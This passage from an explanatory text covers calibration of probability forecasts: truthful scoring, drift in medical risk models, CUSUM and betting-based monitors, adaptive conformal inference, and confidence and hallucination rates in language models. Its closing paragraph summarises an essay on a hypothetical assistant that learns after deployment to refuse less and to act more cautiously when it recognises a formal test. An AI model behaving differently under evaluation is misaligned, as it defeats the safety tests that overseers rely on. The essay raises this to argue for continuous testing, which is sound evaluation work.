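Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues (2024) examined the existing measures in *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* and found that none comes close to reliably rewarding honest forecasts. One of their examples uses the trick, mentioned earlier, of padding a group with events whose outcome is certain. Suppose that 55 of 100 tosses of a fair coin come up heads. A forecaster who honestly stated 0.5 each time has an absolute error of 5. A dishonest forecaster can then state 0.5 for ten more events that it knows won't happen, so that 55 of the 110 forecast events happen and the error falls to zero. Under the Brier score, however, the false forecasts raise the total penalty from 25 to 27.5.

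Haghtalab and colleagues built a measure under which honesty is optimal up to a constant factor. *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) proves that this factor cannot be removed entirely. Suppose a forecaster gives the probability of heads for 20 tosses of a fair coin, which all come up tails, and then forecasts 20 events that are certain to happen. An honest forecaster says 0.5 for each toss and 1 for each certain event, so none of the 20 outcomes forecast at 0.5 happens. If the forecaster keeps saying 0.5 instead, half of the 40 outcomes forecast at 0.5 happen, and the record looks perfectly calibrated. A measure that ignores the order of the forecasts and prefers calibrated records to miscalibrated ones must therefore give the dishonest record a better score. Gokul and colleagues extend the argument to measures that take account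 of order. But 20 tails in a row have a chance of about one in a million, so the incentive to lie can be made extremely small. The measure that Gokul and colleagues propose subtracts an allowance for luck and adds a little of the Brier score. For forecasts made in one batch, *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) describes a measure under which honesty is exactly optimal.

### Calibrated over two years, wrong in both

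The incentive to misreport becomes serious when the world changes. Suppose a forecaster makes 1,000 forecasts a year for two years and states 50% every time. The event happens 300 times in the first year and 700 times in the second. That makes 1,000 events in 2,000 forecasts, so the calibration error is zero by all the measures above. But the forecasts were 20 percentage points too high in the first year and 20 points too low in the second.

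Suppose the forecaster learns at the start of the second year that the rate has risen to 70%. If it honestly switches to 70%, the 200 missing events of the first year stay on its record. If it keeps stating 50%, the extra events of the second year gradually cancel that shortfall. A forecaster can therefore improve its lifetime calibration by following one mistake with the opposite one. The Brier score again favors the honest forecast, averaging 0.21 per forecast in the second year for stating 70% and 0.25 for stating 50%.

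The guarantee to decision makers still holds in this example, but it is worth very little, because it only rules out a better fixed response to each stated value. The forecaster always stated 50%, so the only such responses were to act always or never. A user who should act when the chance is above 60% needed to act in the second year and not in the first, but the forecasts were the same in both years. Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Adaptive Online Multicalibration*, remark that calibration alone "guarantees surprisingly little", because it is an average over the whole sequence.

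A forecaster that is calibrated in each year is also calibrated over both years, because the absolute error of a whole record is never larger than the sum of the errors of its parts. The converse does not hold. In this example, the error is 200 in each year but zero over the whole record.

An obvious remedy is to require calibration within many groups of forecasts at once, which researchers call multicalibration. The groups resemble Dawid's test sets, except that the forecaster knows them in advance and tries to be calibrated on all of them. If each calendar year is a group, the constant 50% forecast fails. But Collina, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* that three groups can be enough to force an error of order T^(2/3), so the improvements below that exponent are impossible here. Multicalibration also helps only if the groups are the right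 ones. If the rate changes in mid-March, that year's group again mixes two different rates.

### Error that adapts to the amount of change

The worst-case bounds assume an adversary, whereas tax law changes a few times a year and doesn't react to forecasts. In May 2026 two teams independently published methods whose error depends on how much the world actually changes. Liu, Luo and Ratliff (2026), in *Adaptive Calibration in Non-Stationary Environments*, measure change in two ways. W is the number of segments within which the chance of the event stays constant. C is the total distance of the chances from their median, added up over all forecasts. Without knowing W or C in advance, their method achieves an absolute error of about

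the smaller of √(WT) and √T + (TC)^(1/3).

Huang and colleagues first proved a bound in terms of segments, and Liu and colleagues proved one in terms of C. After reading each other's papers, both teams found that their methods gave both bounds.

For a million forecasts, again ignoring constants and logarithms, the error is 10,000 in the worst case, 1,000 if the chance never changes and 2,000 if there are four stable segments. C is useful when the chance changes often but only slightly. If the chance moves at every forecast but stays within 0.001 of its median on average, there may be a million segments, which makes √(WT) useless, but C is only 1,000 and the error is again about 2,000. Counting segments works better when the chance is 30% for half the record and 70% for the other half. C is then 200,000, which gives an error of about 6,800, while counting two segments gives about 1,400.

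The improvement comes from using fewer forecast values. Hart's forecaster spreads its forecasts over a grid of 100 values, and random error accumulates separately at each one. The method of Huang and colleagues starts with the single interval from 0 to 1 and forecasts its midpoint. It splits an interval in half after using it often enough that rounding adds more error than random variation does. With a million forecasts, an interval of width 1/4 is split after about 240 uses, and one of width 1/64 after about 60,000. If the true chance is stable, values far from it soon show a clear bias and the method stops using them, so the grid becomes fine only near the true chance. Each time the chance changes, the method refines another region.

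Liu and colleagues needed a different method for the squared error. It works in periods that double in length. In each period, it estimates the chance from the previous period's data and builds a new grid that is finest around that estimate. The squared error is about the smaller of W and (1 + C)^(1/3). With four stable segments in a million forecasts, the error is about 4, compared with 100 in the worst case.

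These are still bounds on the lifetime error, and the constant 50% over two years beats all of them with an error of zero. The proof by Huang and colleagues contains a more useful bound, which limits the bias of each value their method uses over every unbroken stretch of time, not just over the whole record. Suppose the method stated a value near 50% for 100,000 forecasts in a row while the event happened 30% of the time. The gap would be 20,000 events, but the proof limits it to about 2,400, up to constants. Errors this large therefore can't build up in one period and be cancelled in a later one. Over a stretch of only 100 forecasts, however, the limit is too loose to exclude a gap of 20 events.

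How much a firm gains depends on how often the system's error rate changes. At 50 checked answers a day, the accountants collect 18,250 outcomes a year. The worst-case error is then about 690, or 3.8 percentage points per forecast. In a stable world it is about 135, or 0.7 points. Counting segments helps only if there are fewer than about 26 a year, or one every two weeks. A system updated every five hours has about 1,750 versions a year, and each may have its own error rate. If those rates stay within one point of their median on average, the bound based on C still gives an error of about 280, or 1.6 points. If they vary widely, the worst-case error applies.

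The worst-case error is much larger when there are more than two possible outcomes. With ten possible answers to a question, it is of order T^(10/11) for T forecasts, or about 285,000 for a million forecasts, which is too large to be a useful guarantee. *Instance-Adaptive Online Multiclass Multicalibration* (Huang, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2026) reduces this to about 3,200 if the chances of the ten answers never change. Its bounds fall between these two figures when the chances move in only a few independent ways.

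### A guarantee with no truth behind it

Dawid's coherent forecaster is certain that it will be calibrated, but it may be wrong. Foster and Vohra's forecaster will be calibrated unless it has bad luck in its own random draws. It has no prior, considers no hypotheses and doesn't assume that the event has a chance. Its guarantee holds even for the record from the discussion of Peirce in which the error rate keeps swinging between 12% and 28% and never converges.

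Randomized calibration preserves a version of Peirce's claim that induction corrects its own errors, but doesn't require his claim that inquiry has a final opinion to reach. Errors in the record shrink on average, although there may be no final value for the forecasts to approach. But the method can correct the record without correcting an opinion about the next case, as in the two-year example, where the forecaster corrected its record by being wrong again.

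This makes it doubtful that the stated numbers are credences. The main obstacle is that a credence in one claim has to fit with credences in others. An accountant who gives 0.9 to each of two answers being right also has some credence that both are right, and some credence about next month's error rate. The randomized forecaster states only a number for the next event, and neither of these other credences. The random draw is a lesser obstacle, since it usually decides only between neighboring values such as 0.60 and 0.61. The forecaster's number is safe to act on in the limited sense that no fixed correction would have done much better over the whole record.

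Foster and Hart (2023) point out that the guarantee casts doubt on calibration as a test of forecasters, because someone who knows nothing about the weather can pass. An expert adds resolution, the sorting of days by how likely rain is, which calibration doesn't measure.

Foster and Hart therefore proposed a goal they call calibeating, which is to match an expert's sorting while removing the expert's calibration error. A simple method is to report how often the event happened on all earlier occasions when the expert gave the same number. If the tax system gives 0.9 and its earlier answers at 0.9 were right 70% of the time, the method reports 0.7. This keeps the system's knowledge of tax, which no guarantee can replace, and the calibration doesn't depend on the system's own confidence being accurate. According to the 2026 paper, calibration under the Brier score carries over to every bounded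 proper scoring rule, but calibeating doesn't, so a user with different losses may not benefit.

All of these procedures also need the outcomes of their forecasts. The accountants check only 50 home-office answers a day, so the procedure gets no outcomes for the rest. If they choose the 50 at random, the checked answers can represent the others. But if they mainly check answers that customers complain about, the procedure will be calibrated for those answers rather than for all home-office answers.

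## From the 2000s: detecting and repairing lost calibration after deployment

The procedures in the last section require knowing how each forecast turned out. Hospitals record who died and who developed complications, so medicine has some of the longest records of forecasters in use. Many of these forecasters are formulas that nobody changed for years after release, so their records show how calibration worsens as the world changes around a fixed forecaster.

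### Medical risk models that aged

EuroSCORE is a formula that estimates a patient's risk of dying in the hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) describes its record in 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, the average predicted risk was 5.6%, and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, the average prediction had risen to 7.6% and the death rate had fallen to 2.8%, little more than a third of the predicted rate. Surgeons were operating on older patients, which raises the score, while anesthesia, surgery and aftercare had improved.

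Yet the formula still ranked patients well, so a hospital that checked only the ranking would have seen no problem. Its c-statistic, the chance that a patient who died had a higher predicted risk than one who survived, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85.

Surgeons got a replacement, EuroSCORE II, in 2012. Van Dijk, Leeuwenberg and colleagues tested it on 103,404 Dutch operations from 2013 to 2019 (*Dynamics in cardiac surgery*, 2023). It predicted too many deaths in every quarter, with a ratio of observed to expected deaths between 0.50 and 0.95. But its performance didn't change much over the seven years, so it probably fitted Dutch patients badly from the start, and a monitor that detects only change would miss this kind of error.

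In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Sharon Davis and colleagues used common regression and machine-learning methods to build seven models from 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals. They tested the models on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk but came to overestimate that risk. The overestimate grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest and the neural network. Much of the change occurred because acute kidney injury became rarer. Its frequency fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, according to Van Calster and colleagues, so a model that kept predicting 7.7% on average would have ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of about 0.81.

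*Maintaining a National Acute Kidney Injury Risk Prediction Model* (Davis, Brown and colleagues, 2022) examined how such errors affected the same department's comparisons of its 18 regions, which used a model of kidney injury after cardiac catheterization. Across 90,295 procedures from 2013 to 2019, the ratio of observed to predicted injuries was 0.75 for the original model. Because the model predicted too many injuries, most regions appeared to be doing better than expected. With an updated model, 16 regions were performing as expected and two were doing increasingly badly.

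The newest comparable evidence comes from *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, July 2026), which followed four AI systems in one large healthcare organization for 18 to 24 months while the models stayed unchanged. The main measure was the calibration slope, the factor by which an analyst has to multiply a model's log odds to fit the outcomes. A slope of 1 is ideal. With a slope of 0.7 and no other bias, events given a 90% probability happen 82% of the time, and events given 10% happen 18% of the time. Before release, the four slopes were between 0.99 and 1.03. From the seventh month on, they were 0.71, 0.69, 0.85 and 0.89. In the two systems with the largest losses, the slope fell below 0.9 within the first six months, while the models' ranking of cases barely changed. Kopanitsa anonymized the systems, so outsiders can't easily check the figures.

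Calibration doesn't always fade. *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys* (Ma, Jia and Zhang, 2026) cites a study of suicide-risk models in which both ranking and calibration held up over about 13.1 million later visits. Developers have to keep checking because they can't tell in advance whether their system will stay calibrated.

### Why a daily test raises false alarms

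Suppose the tax system assigns a probability of 0.9 to every home-office answer and is right 90% of the time. Each evening the firm runs a statistical test on that day's results, and the test gives a false alarm on 5% of days. The chance of two weeks without a false alarm is 0.95¹⁴, or 49%. The chance of a year without one is 0.95³⁶⁵, or less than one in 100 million, and the firm would average about 18 a year. If it tests the entire record to date each evening, the tests overlap and false alarms come more slowly, but the firm will still get one eventually.

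The firm could set a stricter limit and react only when at least 15 of the day's 50 checked answers are wrong. At a true error rate of 10%, this happens about once in 13,500 days. A rise to 30% would trigger the alarm within two days on average. But if the rate rose to 15%, only one day in 190 would have 15 or more errors, so the firm would take about half a year on average to notice. The test is slow to detect such a small rise because it uses only one day's answers at a time.

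### The CUSUM chart

In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way to accumulate that evidence, the cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which factories adopted for quality control. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2026; first released October 2025) adapts the chart to stated probabilities. It needs only the forecasts and the outcomes, so someone without access to the model can run it.

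The user first chooses a form of miscalibration that would be important to catch, described by two numbers, δ and γ:

adjusted odds = δ × (stated odds)^γ.

With δ = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the event's true odds are twice the stated ones. With γ below 1, the stated probabilities are too extreme. For each outcome, the chart compares the probability under this alternative with the stated probability and keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

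Wₜ = ln(adjusted probability of the outcome / stated probability of the outcome)

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + Wₜ).

In the tax case, the event is a wrong answer, and its stated probability is 10%. Doubling the odds from 1/9 to 2/9 gives an adjusted probability of 18.2%. Each wrong answer then adds 0.60 to the total, and each right answer subtracts 0.095. At an error rate of 10%, the total falls by an average of 0.026 per answer and keeps returning to zero. It rises by an average of 0.009 per answer at an error rate of 15%, and by 0.113 at 30%.

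The alarm sounds when the total passes a limit. By standard approximations, a limit of about 9.5 makes false alarms as rare as they were with the daily threshold of 15 errors. The chart then detects a rise to 30% in just under two days, about as fast as the daily count, but it detects a rise to 15% in about two weeks instead of half a year.

Franck and colleagues recompute the limit at each step, because how fast the total can grow by luck depends on the probabilities the system states. They simulate thousands of sets of outcomes using those probabilities, compute the total for each set, and choose a limit that only a small, preset share of the totals exceeds. In simulations with a share of 0.5%, calibrated forecasts ran for 205 to 234 steps on average before a false alarm. When the true odds or log odds were double or half the stated ones, the alarm came after 14 to 43 steps on average.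 A firm that checks 50 answers a day would get a false alarm about every four days at that share, so it would need a much smaller one.

They also tested the chart on an image classifier that estimates the probability that a picture contains a vehicle rather than an animal. They trained and recalibrated the classifier without any pictures of birds or airplanes, and set the false-alarm share at one in 100,000. The chart raised no alarm during the first 3,500 pictures. From the 3,501st on, half of the pictures were of birds and airplanes, and the chart raised an alarm at the 3,533rd. The test was favorable because the change was sudden and affected half of the pictures. The choice of alternative also mattered. Of the four charts that Franck and colleagues ran on this record, two detected the change and two missed it because they were set to detect errors in the opposite direction.

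### An alarm with a lifetime guarantee

A CUSUM chart limits how often false alarms occur, but the chance of at least one still grows over time. With a rate of one false alarm per 100,000 checked answers and 18,250 answers checked a year, that chance is about 17% after the first year and eventually approaches 100%. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, March 2026) presents PITMonitor, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm below 5%, however long it runs and however often anyone looks at it. It is named after the probability integral transform, which is the probability that a forecast gave to values at or below the one that occurred. For example, if a system gives a 70% probability to a temperature of 20 degrees or less, and the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, the transform is 0.7.

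PITMonitor ranks each new transform among all the earlier ones. As long as nothing changes, every rank is equally likely. The monitor bets against this by staking imaginary money on the ranks that have come up most often so far. If the forecasts start to run too low, the new transforms will cluster in the top ranks, and the monitor's imaginary money will begin to grow.

While nothing changes, no betting strategy makes a profit on average, because the bettor's wealth is a martingale. Suppose a bettor starts with $1, can't go into debt and stops on reaching $20. If the chance of reaching $20 were above 5%, the expected final wealth would be above $1, which is impossible in a fair game. The French mathematician Jean Ville published this inequality in 1939. The monitor therefore raises the alarm when its wealth reaches 20 times its initial stake, which keeps the chance of a false alarm at or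 below 5%.

Nobody knows when a change will come, so the monitor divides its initial stake among all possible starting times. Half goes to bets that start at the first observation, a sixth to those that start at the second, and in general 1/(t(t + 1)) to those that start at observation t. Bets that start at the 1,000th observation get about a millionth of the stake, so they have to grow about 20 million times to raise the alarm by themselves. The lifetime guarantee therefore makes late changes harder to detect.

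Farran tested the monitor on 10,000 simulated streams for each of three kinds of drift, with a change after 2,500 observations. It raised a false alarm before the change in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in the other 96.2%. The average delay was 77 observations for a sudden change that affected all inputs, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small region of the inputs and spread. At 50 checks a day, these delays would be about a day and a half, four days and five weeks. ADWIN, an older detector that compares averages within a window of adjustable length, needed 27, 27 and 115 observations and had fewer false alarms, at 0.9%. But its guarantee covers a single window, so its false alarms can accumulate on a longer stream.

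Four of the seven older detectors, run with their default settings, raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams. One of them was the Page–Hinkley test, which Franck and colleagues say is mathematically a CUSUM, so its false alarms here were probably due to the settings rather than the method.

PITMonitor tests whether calibration is stable, not whether it is good. It would not have flagged a score that was equally wrong every year, as EuroSCORE II roughly was in the Netherlands, whereas a CUSUM chart would have. It can also raise an alarm when calibration improves, so every successful update to a continually updated system may trigger it. The firm would have to restart the monitor after each deliberate change, and every restart brings a new 5% chance of a false alarm. A system with a new version every five hours would hardly ever run long enough between restarts for the monitor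 to detect anything.

### Adaptive conformal inference

After an alarm, someone still has to repair the system's calibration. Adaptive conformal inference, which Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed in 2021, makes a small repair after every outcome by adjusting the system's prediction sets, or lists of possible answers.

Ordinary conformal prediction works with any model that can score how badly a candidate answer fits the question. For 90% coverage, it finds the 90th percentile of the correct answers' scores in past checked cases, then lists every candidate whose score is no higher. This works if new cases resemble the old ones. After a change in the tax rules, the correct answers may fit worse than they used to, so that the lists omit them more than 10% of the time.

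Gibbs and Candès replace the fixed error rate with one that moves. Let a be the target error rate, aₜ the rate used to build the set for case t, and γ a step size. Let missₜ be 1 if the set misses the right answer and 0 if it contains it. The update rule is

aₜ₊₁ = aₜ + γ(a − missₜ).

With a target of 0.1 and a step of 0.01, every miss lowers aₜ by 0.009, which lengthens the next list, and every hit raises it by 0.001, which shortens the next list. The two effects balance when one case in ten is a miss. If aₜ falls below 0, the list contains every possible answer and can't miss. If aₜ rises above 1, the list is empty and must miss. So aₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ.

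The guarantee follows by adding up the updates. After T cases, the total change in the working rate is

aₜ₌ₜₒₜₐₗ − a₁ = γ × (T × a − number of misses),

where the left side is the rate after the last update minus the starting rate. Dividing by γT shows that the average miss rate differs from the target by at most

(max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + γ) / (γT).

With a₁ = 0.1 and a step of 0.01, the bound after 10,000 cases is (0.9 + 0.01) / (0.01 × 10,000) = 0.0091. Average coverage is then between 89.1% and 90.9%, however the tax rules changed in the meantime. At 50 checks a day, 10,000 cases take 200 days. After 1,000 cases the bound is still 9.1 percentage points, so average coverage could be anywhere from about 81% to 99%. A step of 0.1 would tighten the bound for 10,000 cases to 0.1 points, but a single miss could then lower the working rate from 0.1 to 0.01 and make the next list much longer.

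### Coverage that means little at any moment

The proof doesn't depend on the quality of the model, so the guarantee can hold even when the system's lists are useless. A system could list every possible answer in nine cases out of ten and nothing in the tenth. Its coverage would be 90%, but no customer would learn anything from a list. Coverage of 80% in one year and 100% in the next also averages 90%, with opposite errors canceling as in the two-year example. The update rule can itself cause milder swings of this kind, because it responds to a run of misses by making the lists too long.

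Later methods avoid some of these failures. In 2022 Osbert Bastani and colleagues published a method whose coverage holds separately for each cutoff it uses and for each group of cases chosen in advance. The trick with full and empty lists doesn't meet this requirement, since full lists are always right and empty ones never are. Gibbs and Candès later ran several step sizes at once, shifting weight towards those that had recently done best with an update like the one in the fixed-share algorithm. Their bounds apply to shorter stretches of the record as well as the whole.

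These answers are partial. If the firm doesn't think to treat renters as a group, coverage among renters can still be poor. And if the rules may change in any way overnight, only a list of every possible answer is sure to have 90% coverage tomorrow.

### Recalibrate, retrain or withdraw

Adaptive conformal inference also leaves the system's stated probabilities unchanged. If these are miscalibrated, the simplest repair is often intercept recalibration, which multiplies the odds of every forecast by a single factor. If answers given a probability of 0.9 are right only 70% of the time, their odds must fall from 9 to 7/3, so the factor is 7/27. The same factor lowers a forecast of 0.95 to 0.83. Retraining re-estimates all of the model's parameters and can also improve the ranking of forecasts, but it needs more data.

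To measure how many new outcomes a repair needs, Ma and colleagues fitted a score for suicide attempts in the past year to a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it unchanged to four later surveys. They then tried to repair it with between 250 and 4,000 new outcomes. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 250 outcomes included only about 25 attempts. With so few, refitting the whole score lowered the c-statistic by about 0.04 compared with leaving the score alone, and intercept recalibration beat refitting in all 50 repetitions. Intercept recalibration estimates only one number, but it still met the study's standard for close calibration in only 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 outcomes, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000. The firm would need 20 to 40 days to check 1,000 to 2,000 answers.

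*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that every updating strategy did better than none, and that refitting never did better than recalibration. Recalibration's advantage was clearest when updates were frequent and used only recent data. In the Veterans Affairs study, Davis and colleagues compared retraining every year with monitoring performance and choosing when and how to repair the model. Annual retraining updated the model five times and ended with an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.94. The monitoring strategy retrained once, recalibrated twice and ended at 1.01.

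Developers can automate both the detection and the repair of lost calibration. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for hospitalized COVID-19 patients. Every 500 patients, the model computed its calibration error over the last 2,000 and updated itself if the error exceeded 0.03. All the updating methods tested ranked patients about equally well and greatly improved calibration. The developers chose the method that adjusts only an intercept and a slope because it needs fewer patients.

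*A next-generation prediction risk model for acute myocardial infarction* proposes, but does not test, recalibrating a model when its ratio of observed to expected cases has moved by 20%, and retraining it only if the distribution of the data has shifted. This threshold is generous, because a model whose ratio has fallen from 1 to 0.8 predicts a quarter more cases than occur. In *Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance*, the ratio for an unchanged model of severe tooth loss fell by slightly more than 20%, from 1.01 in 2016 to 0.79 in 2024.

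Franck and colleagues advise against recalibrating automatically after an alarm, because it is important to find out why the forecasts stopped matching the outcomes. Their experiment supports this. Recalibration would have made the classifier less confident about trucks and cats, which it still recognized as well as before, when the problem was that it had not been trained on airplanes. Automatic repair is easier to defend when the cause is a slow change in how common the event is, as with kidney injury.

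When a continually updated system loses calibration, the firm should first check whether one of its own updates caused the loss. If so, it can go back to an earlier version. This won't help if the law has changed, because the earlier version will be wrong too. If accuracy has fallen too far, the firm can withdraw the system from the affected questions until a retrained version passes its checks. In the earlier example of review costs, a review was worthwhile whenever the probability of a right answer was below 0.8. At the recalibrated probability of 0.7, an accountant should review every home-office answer, so recalibration has in effect withdrawn the system from answering these questions alone.

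### Outcomes that come late or never

All these methods require known outcomes. In Kopanitsa's study, doctors knew within one to three days whether a patient had moved to intensive care, but confirming a diagnosis in the outpatient system took two to eight weeks. If developers replaced that system every five hours, they could release about 270 newer versions before the last diagnoses for one version were confirmed.

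Delay can also destabilize a repair. Suppose the firm uses adaptive conformal inference with a step of 0.01, checks 50 answers a day and gets each result a week late. The tax rules change, and the lists start to miss 30% of the right answers. The bad results begin to arrive a week later, and within a day the working error rate falls from 0.1 to 0, so the lists contain every possible answer. Another six days of bad results are still to come, and they push the rate down to about −0.6. Since each hit raises it by only 0.001, the lists remain useless for almost three weeks.

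While they wait for outcomes, developers can watch signals that don't depend on them. In Kopanitsa's four systems, missing inputs and late data tended to increase before or as calibration declined, and were more closely associated with the decline than changes in patient demographics were. Such signals can prompt an earlier check, but they can't measure calibration and would usually miss a rewritten deduction.

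The firm never learns some outcomes. Suppose it learns the results of 60 out of 100 answers, and 6 of those 60 were wrong. If the other 40 are similar, the overall error rate is 10%. But they may differ, because customers who got a bad answer may be the ones who don't come back. If nothing is known about the other 40, the error rate could be anywhere from 6% to 46%, and a longer record with the same share of outcomes missing won't narrow that range.

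### Predictions that change the outcome

A complete and punctual record can still mislead if people act on the forecasts. Van Calster and colleagues point out that a successful risk model may invalidate its own predictions, because doctors treat the patients it flags and prevent some of the events. Suppose a model correctly gives 1,000 patients a 30% risk of dying if their treatment stays the same. Doctors respond with a treatment that halves the risk, and about 150 patients die instead of 300. A calibration chart will show that the model overestimated the risk, although its estimate was correct for the original treatment.

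Retraining then does harm if the new data don't record the treatment, because the next version learns that such patients have a 15% risk. If that is too low to trigger a warning, doctors go back to the old treatment and 300 of the next 1,000 patients die. The version after that learns the 30% risk again, and the cycle repeats. In the similar loop at the tax firm, an accountant could still check the system's original answer, but nobody can observe how a treated patient would have fared without the treatment.

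A forecast can also cause the outcome it predicts. If doctors stop treating patients with a 90% predicted risk of death, about 90% of them may die, even if treatment would have saved half. The model then looks well calibrated, and comparing its forecasts with outcomes won't reveal the problem.

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers feedback loops in high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. These can include medical devices but probably not a tax adviser. Developers must eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs to later operation, and they must take suitable measures against any loops that remain. The article doesn't specify a test for finding a loop. In the hospital example, a developer would at least have to record which patients the model flagged and how doctors then treated them. Comparing similar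 patients with and without the treatment could then give an estimate of the risk without treatment, though doctors usually have reasons for treating one patient and not another. Withholding some warnings at random would give a better estimate, but few hospitals would accept that when the warnings save lives.

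## From 2017: language models whose weights are retrained in sequence

The medical models in the last section lost calibration because patients and treatments changed while the formula stayed the same. Developers of language models also change the model itself, and each round of training can alter its confidence even if the facts don't change. In 2017 Chuan Guo and colleagues reported that modern deep networks were more accurate than older ones but much too confident. Their simplest fix, temperature scaling, divides the scores that a network converts into probabilities by a number T, which is fitted on examples kept out of training. With two candidate answers, a T of 2 turns odds of 9 to 1 into their square root, 3 to 1, which lowers a probability of 0.9 to 0.75. Accuracy doesn't change, because the answers keep the same ranking.

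Large language models at first looked better. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that models trained only to predict text were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format. Further training on human feedback, which rewards answers that people prefer, distorted their probabilities. Adjusting the temperature largely corrected this. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 also showed that the model was well calibrated before this kind of training and less so after it. Calibration can also worsen during ordinary training. *Phases of Uncertainty* (Durai, 2025) found that GPT-2 models started out cautious and fairly well calibrated, but became more confident and less well calibrated in the later phases.

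### How often leading models guess

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2025) introduced a test of factual questions that models may decline to answer, because grading that doesn't penalize wrong answers rewards guessing. The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that weren't correct, including partial answers and refusals. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives a November 2026 rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. The firm's October figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 50%. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists rates of 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

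A model can know a lot and still have a high rate. Claude Fable 5.1 answered 68% of the questions correctly, the best result on that list. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 46, so it got about 22% wrong and guessed on roughly two thirds of the questions it couldn't answer. Judging by its figures, Gemini 4 Carbon got only about 59% right but less than 5% wrong, for a higher net score of 54.

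The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration either. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with a credence of 0.6 in each answer, and 60 of the answers are right. The model is perfectly calibrated, and answering every question is its best policy under the net score, which adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one. Yet its hallucination rate is 100%, because it never declined to answer.

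The rate does show how much a new version can change a model's willingness to guess. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that the rate had fallen from 92% to 51% with GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. A year earlier Google's best model, Gemini 3 Pro, had a rate of 88%, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, so the older and newer figures are only roughly comparable. But anyone who had learned how far to trust one of these models would have had to learn this again for its successor.

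### Three ways to read a model's credence

A language model writes one token at a time and computes a probability for every possible next token. On a multiple-choice question, the probability of the letter "B" can serve as the credence in answer B. For a written answer, an analyst can multiply the probabilities of its tokens, but the product is the probability only of that exact wording. If the tax system could express "yes" in three ways, each with a probability of 0.3, each wording would look doubtful even though the total probability of "yes" is 0.9. Long answers also look doubtful, because multiplying the probabilities of 50 tokens at 0.98 each gives only 0.36.

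Another way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it how sure it is. An answer such as "90%" is easy to read, but the model generates it like any other text, so it may not match the token probabilities. If people reward confident answers during training, the model may learn to write "90%" whether or not it is usually right.

Analysts can also ask a model the same question 20 times, group the answers by meaning, and use the share in the largest group as a measure of confidence. This requires no access to the model's internal probabilities, but it takes 20 times as much computation as a single answer.

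These signals can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose the tax system reasons in writing before it answers, and 12 of 20 attempts conclude that a customer can claim the deduction, so agreement among the attempts is 0.6. Within each attempt, the final "yes" or "no" may still have a probability of 0.99, because the reasoning before it has already determined the answer. If every attempt ends with "I am 90% sure", the system has three different credences in the same claim. All three could also be close to 1 and wrong, for instance if the system had learned only the old tax rule. Accountants therefore have to check each signal against outcomes separately, and a correction fitted to one won't correct the others.

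### New versions and learning during use

In late 2026, most language models are still updated through separate versions, and each version's weights stay frozen after release. For example, GPT-6 Astra, with knowledge up to April 2026, was available by early September. By mid-November OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra, which Artificial Analysis recommends instead in *GPT-6 Astra*.

Developers can make a new version of a model without retraining the whole network. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, the addition is the product of two narrow tables, 4,096 by 16 and 16 by 4,096, so developers train about 131,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Transformer reports that Google lets customers adapt its Gemini models this way. A firm may therefore be using a version that Google never tested.

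Learning during use remains mostly experimental. Google's Titans design keeps the main model frozen but adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when something unexpected happens. Cursor's Composer is an intermediate case because it keeps learning from users' sessions in a five-hour cycle, but the team tests and freezes each version before release.

Learning without checked answers poses a particular risk to calibration. Some image classifiers adapt to new conditions, such as fog, by treating their own predictions as correct, so they get no outcomes that could correct a confident mistake. Most of these methods work by increasing the model's confidence, and *Conformal Uncertainty Indicator for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) warns that the predictions may become overconfident and less calibrated.

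### Evaluations with an expiry date

A calibration test describes only the version tested. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2026) argues that the same limit applies to safety evaluations in general. A government institute's report on a frozen model stays valid until the next release, but if the model learns from its users, it soon differs from the one in the report.

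The essay describes a hypothetical coding assistant that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss vulnerabilities with it, so it learns more about exploiting them. Users who object to its refusals often have legitimate reasons, so it learns to refuse less. It may also learn to recognize the style of a formal test and behave more cautiously there than elsewhere. All of this can happen without an attack. The essay suggests continuous testing, but only as a partial remedy, because the model may learn from the tests too. It also suggests retesting whenever a model has moved too far from its tested state, logging what it learns, and checking whether the internal mechanisms behind its refusals still work.

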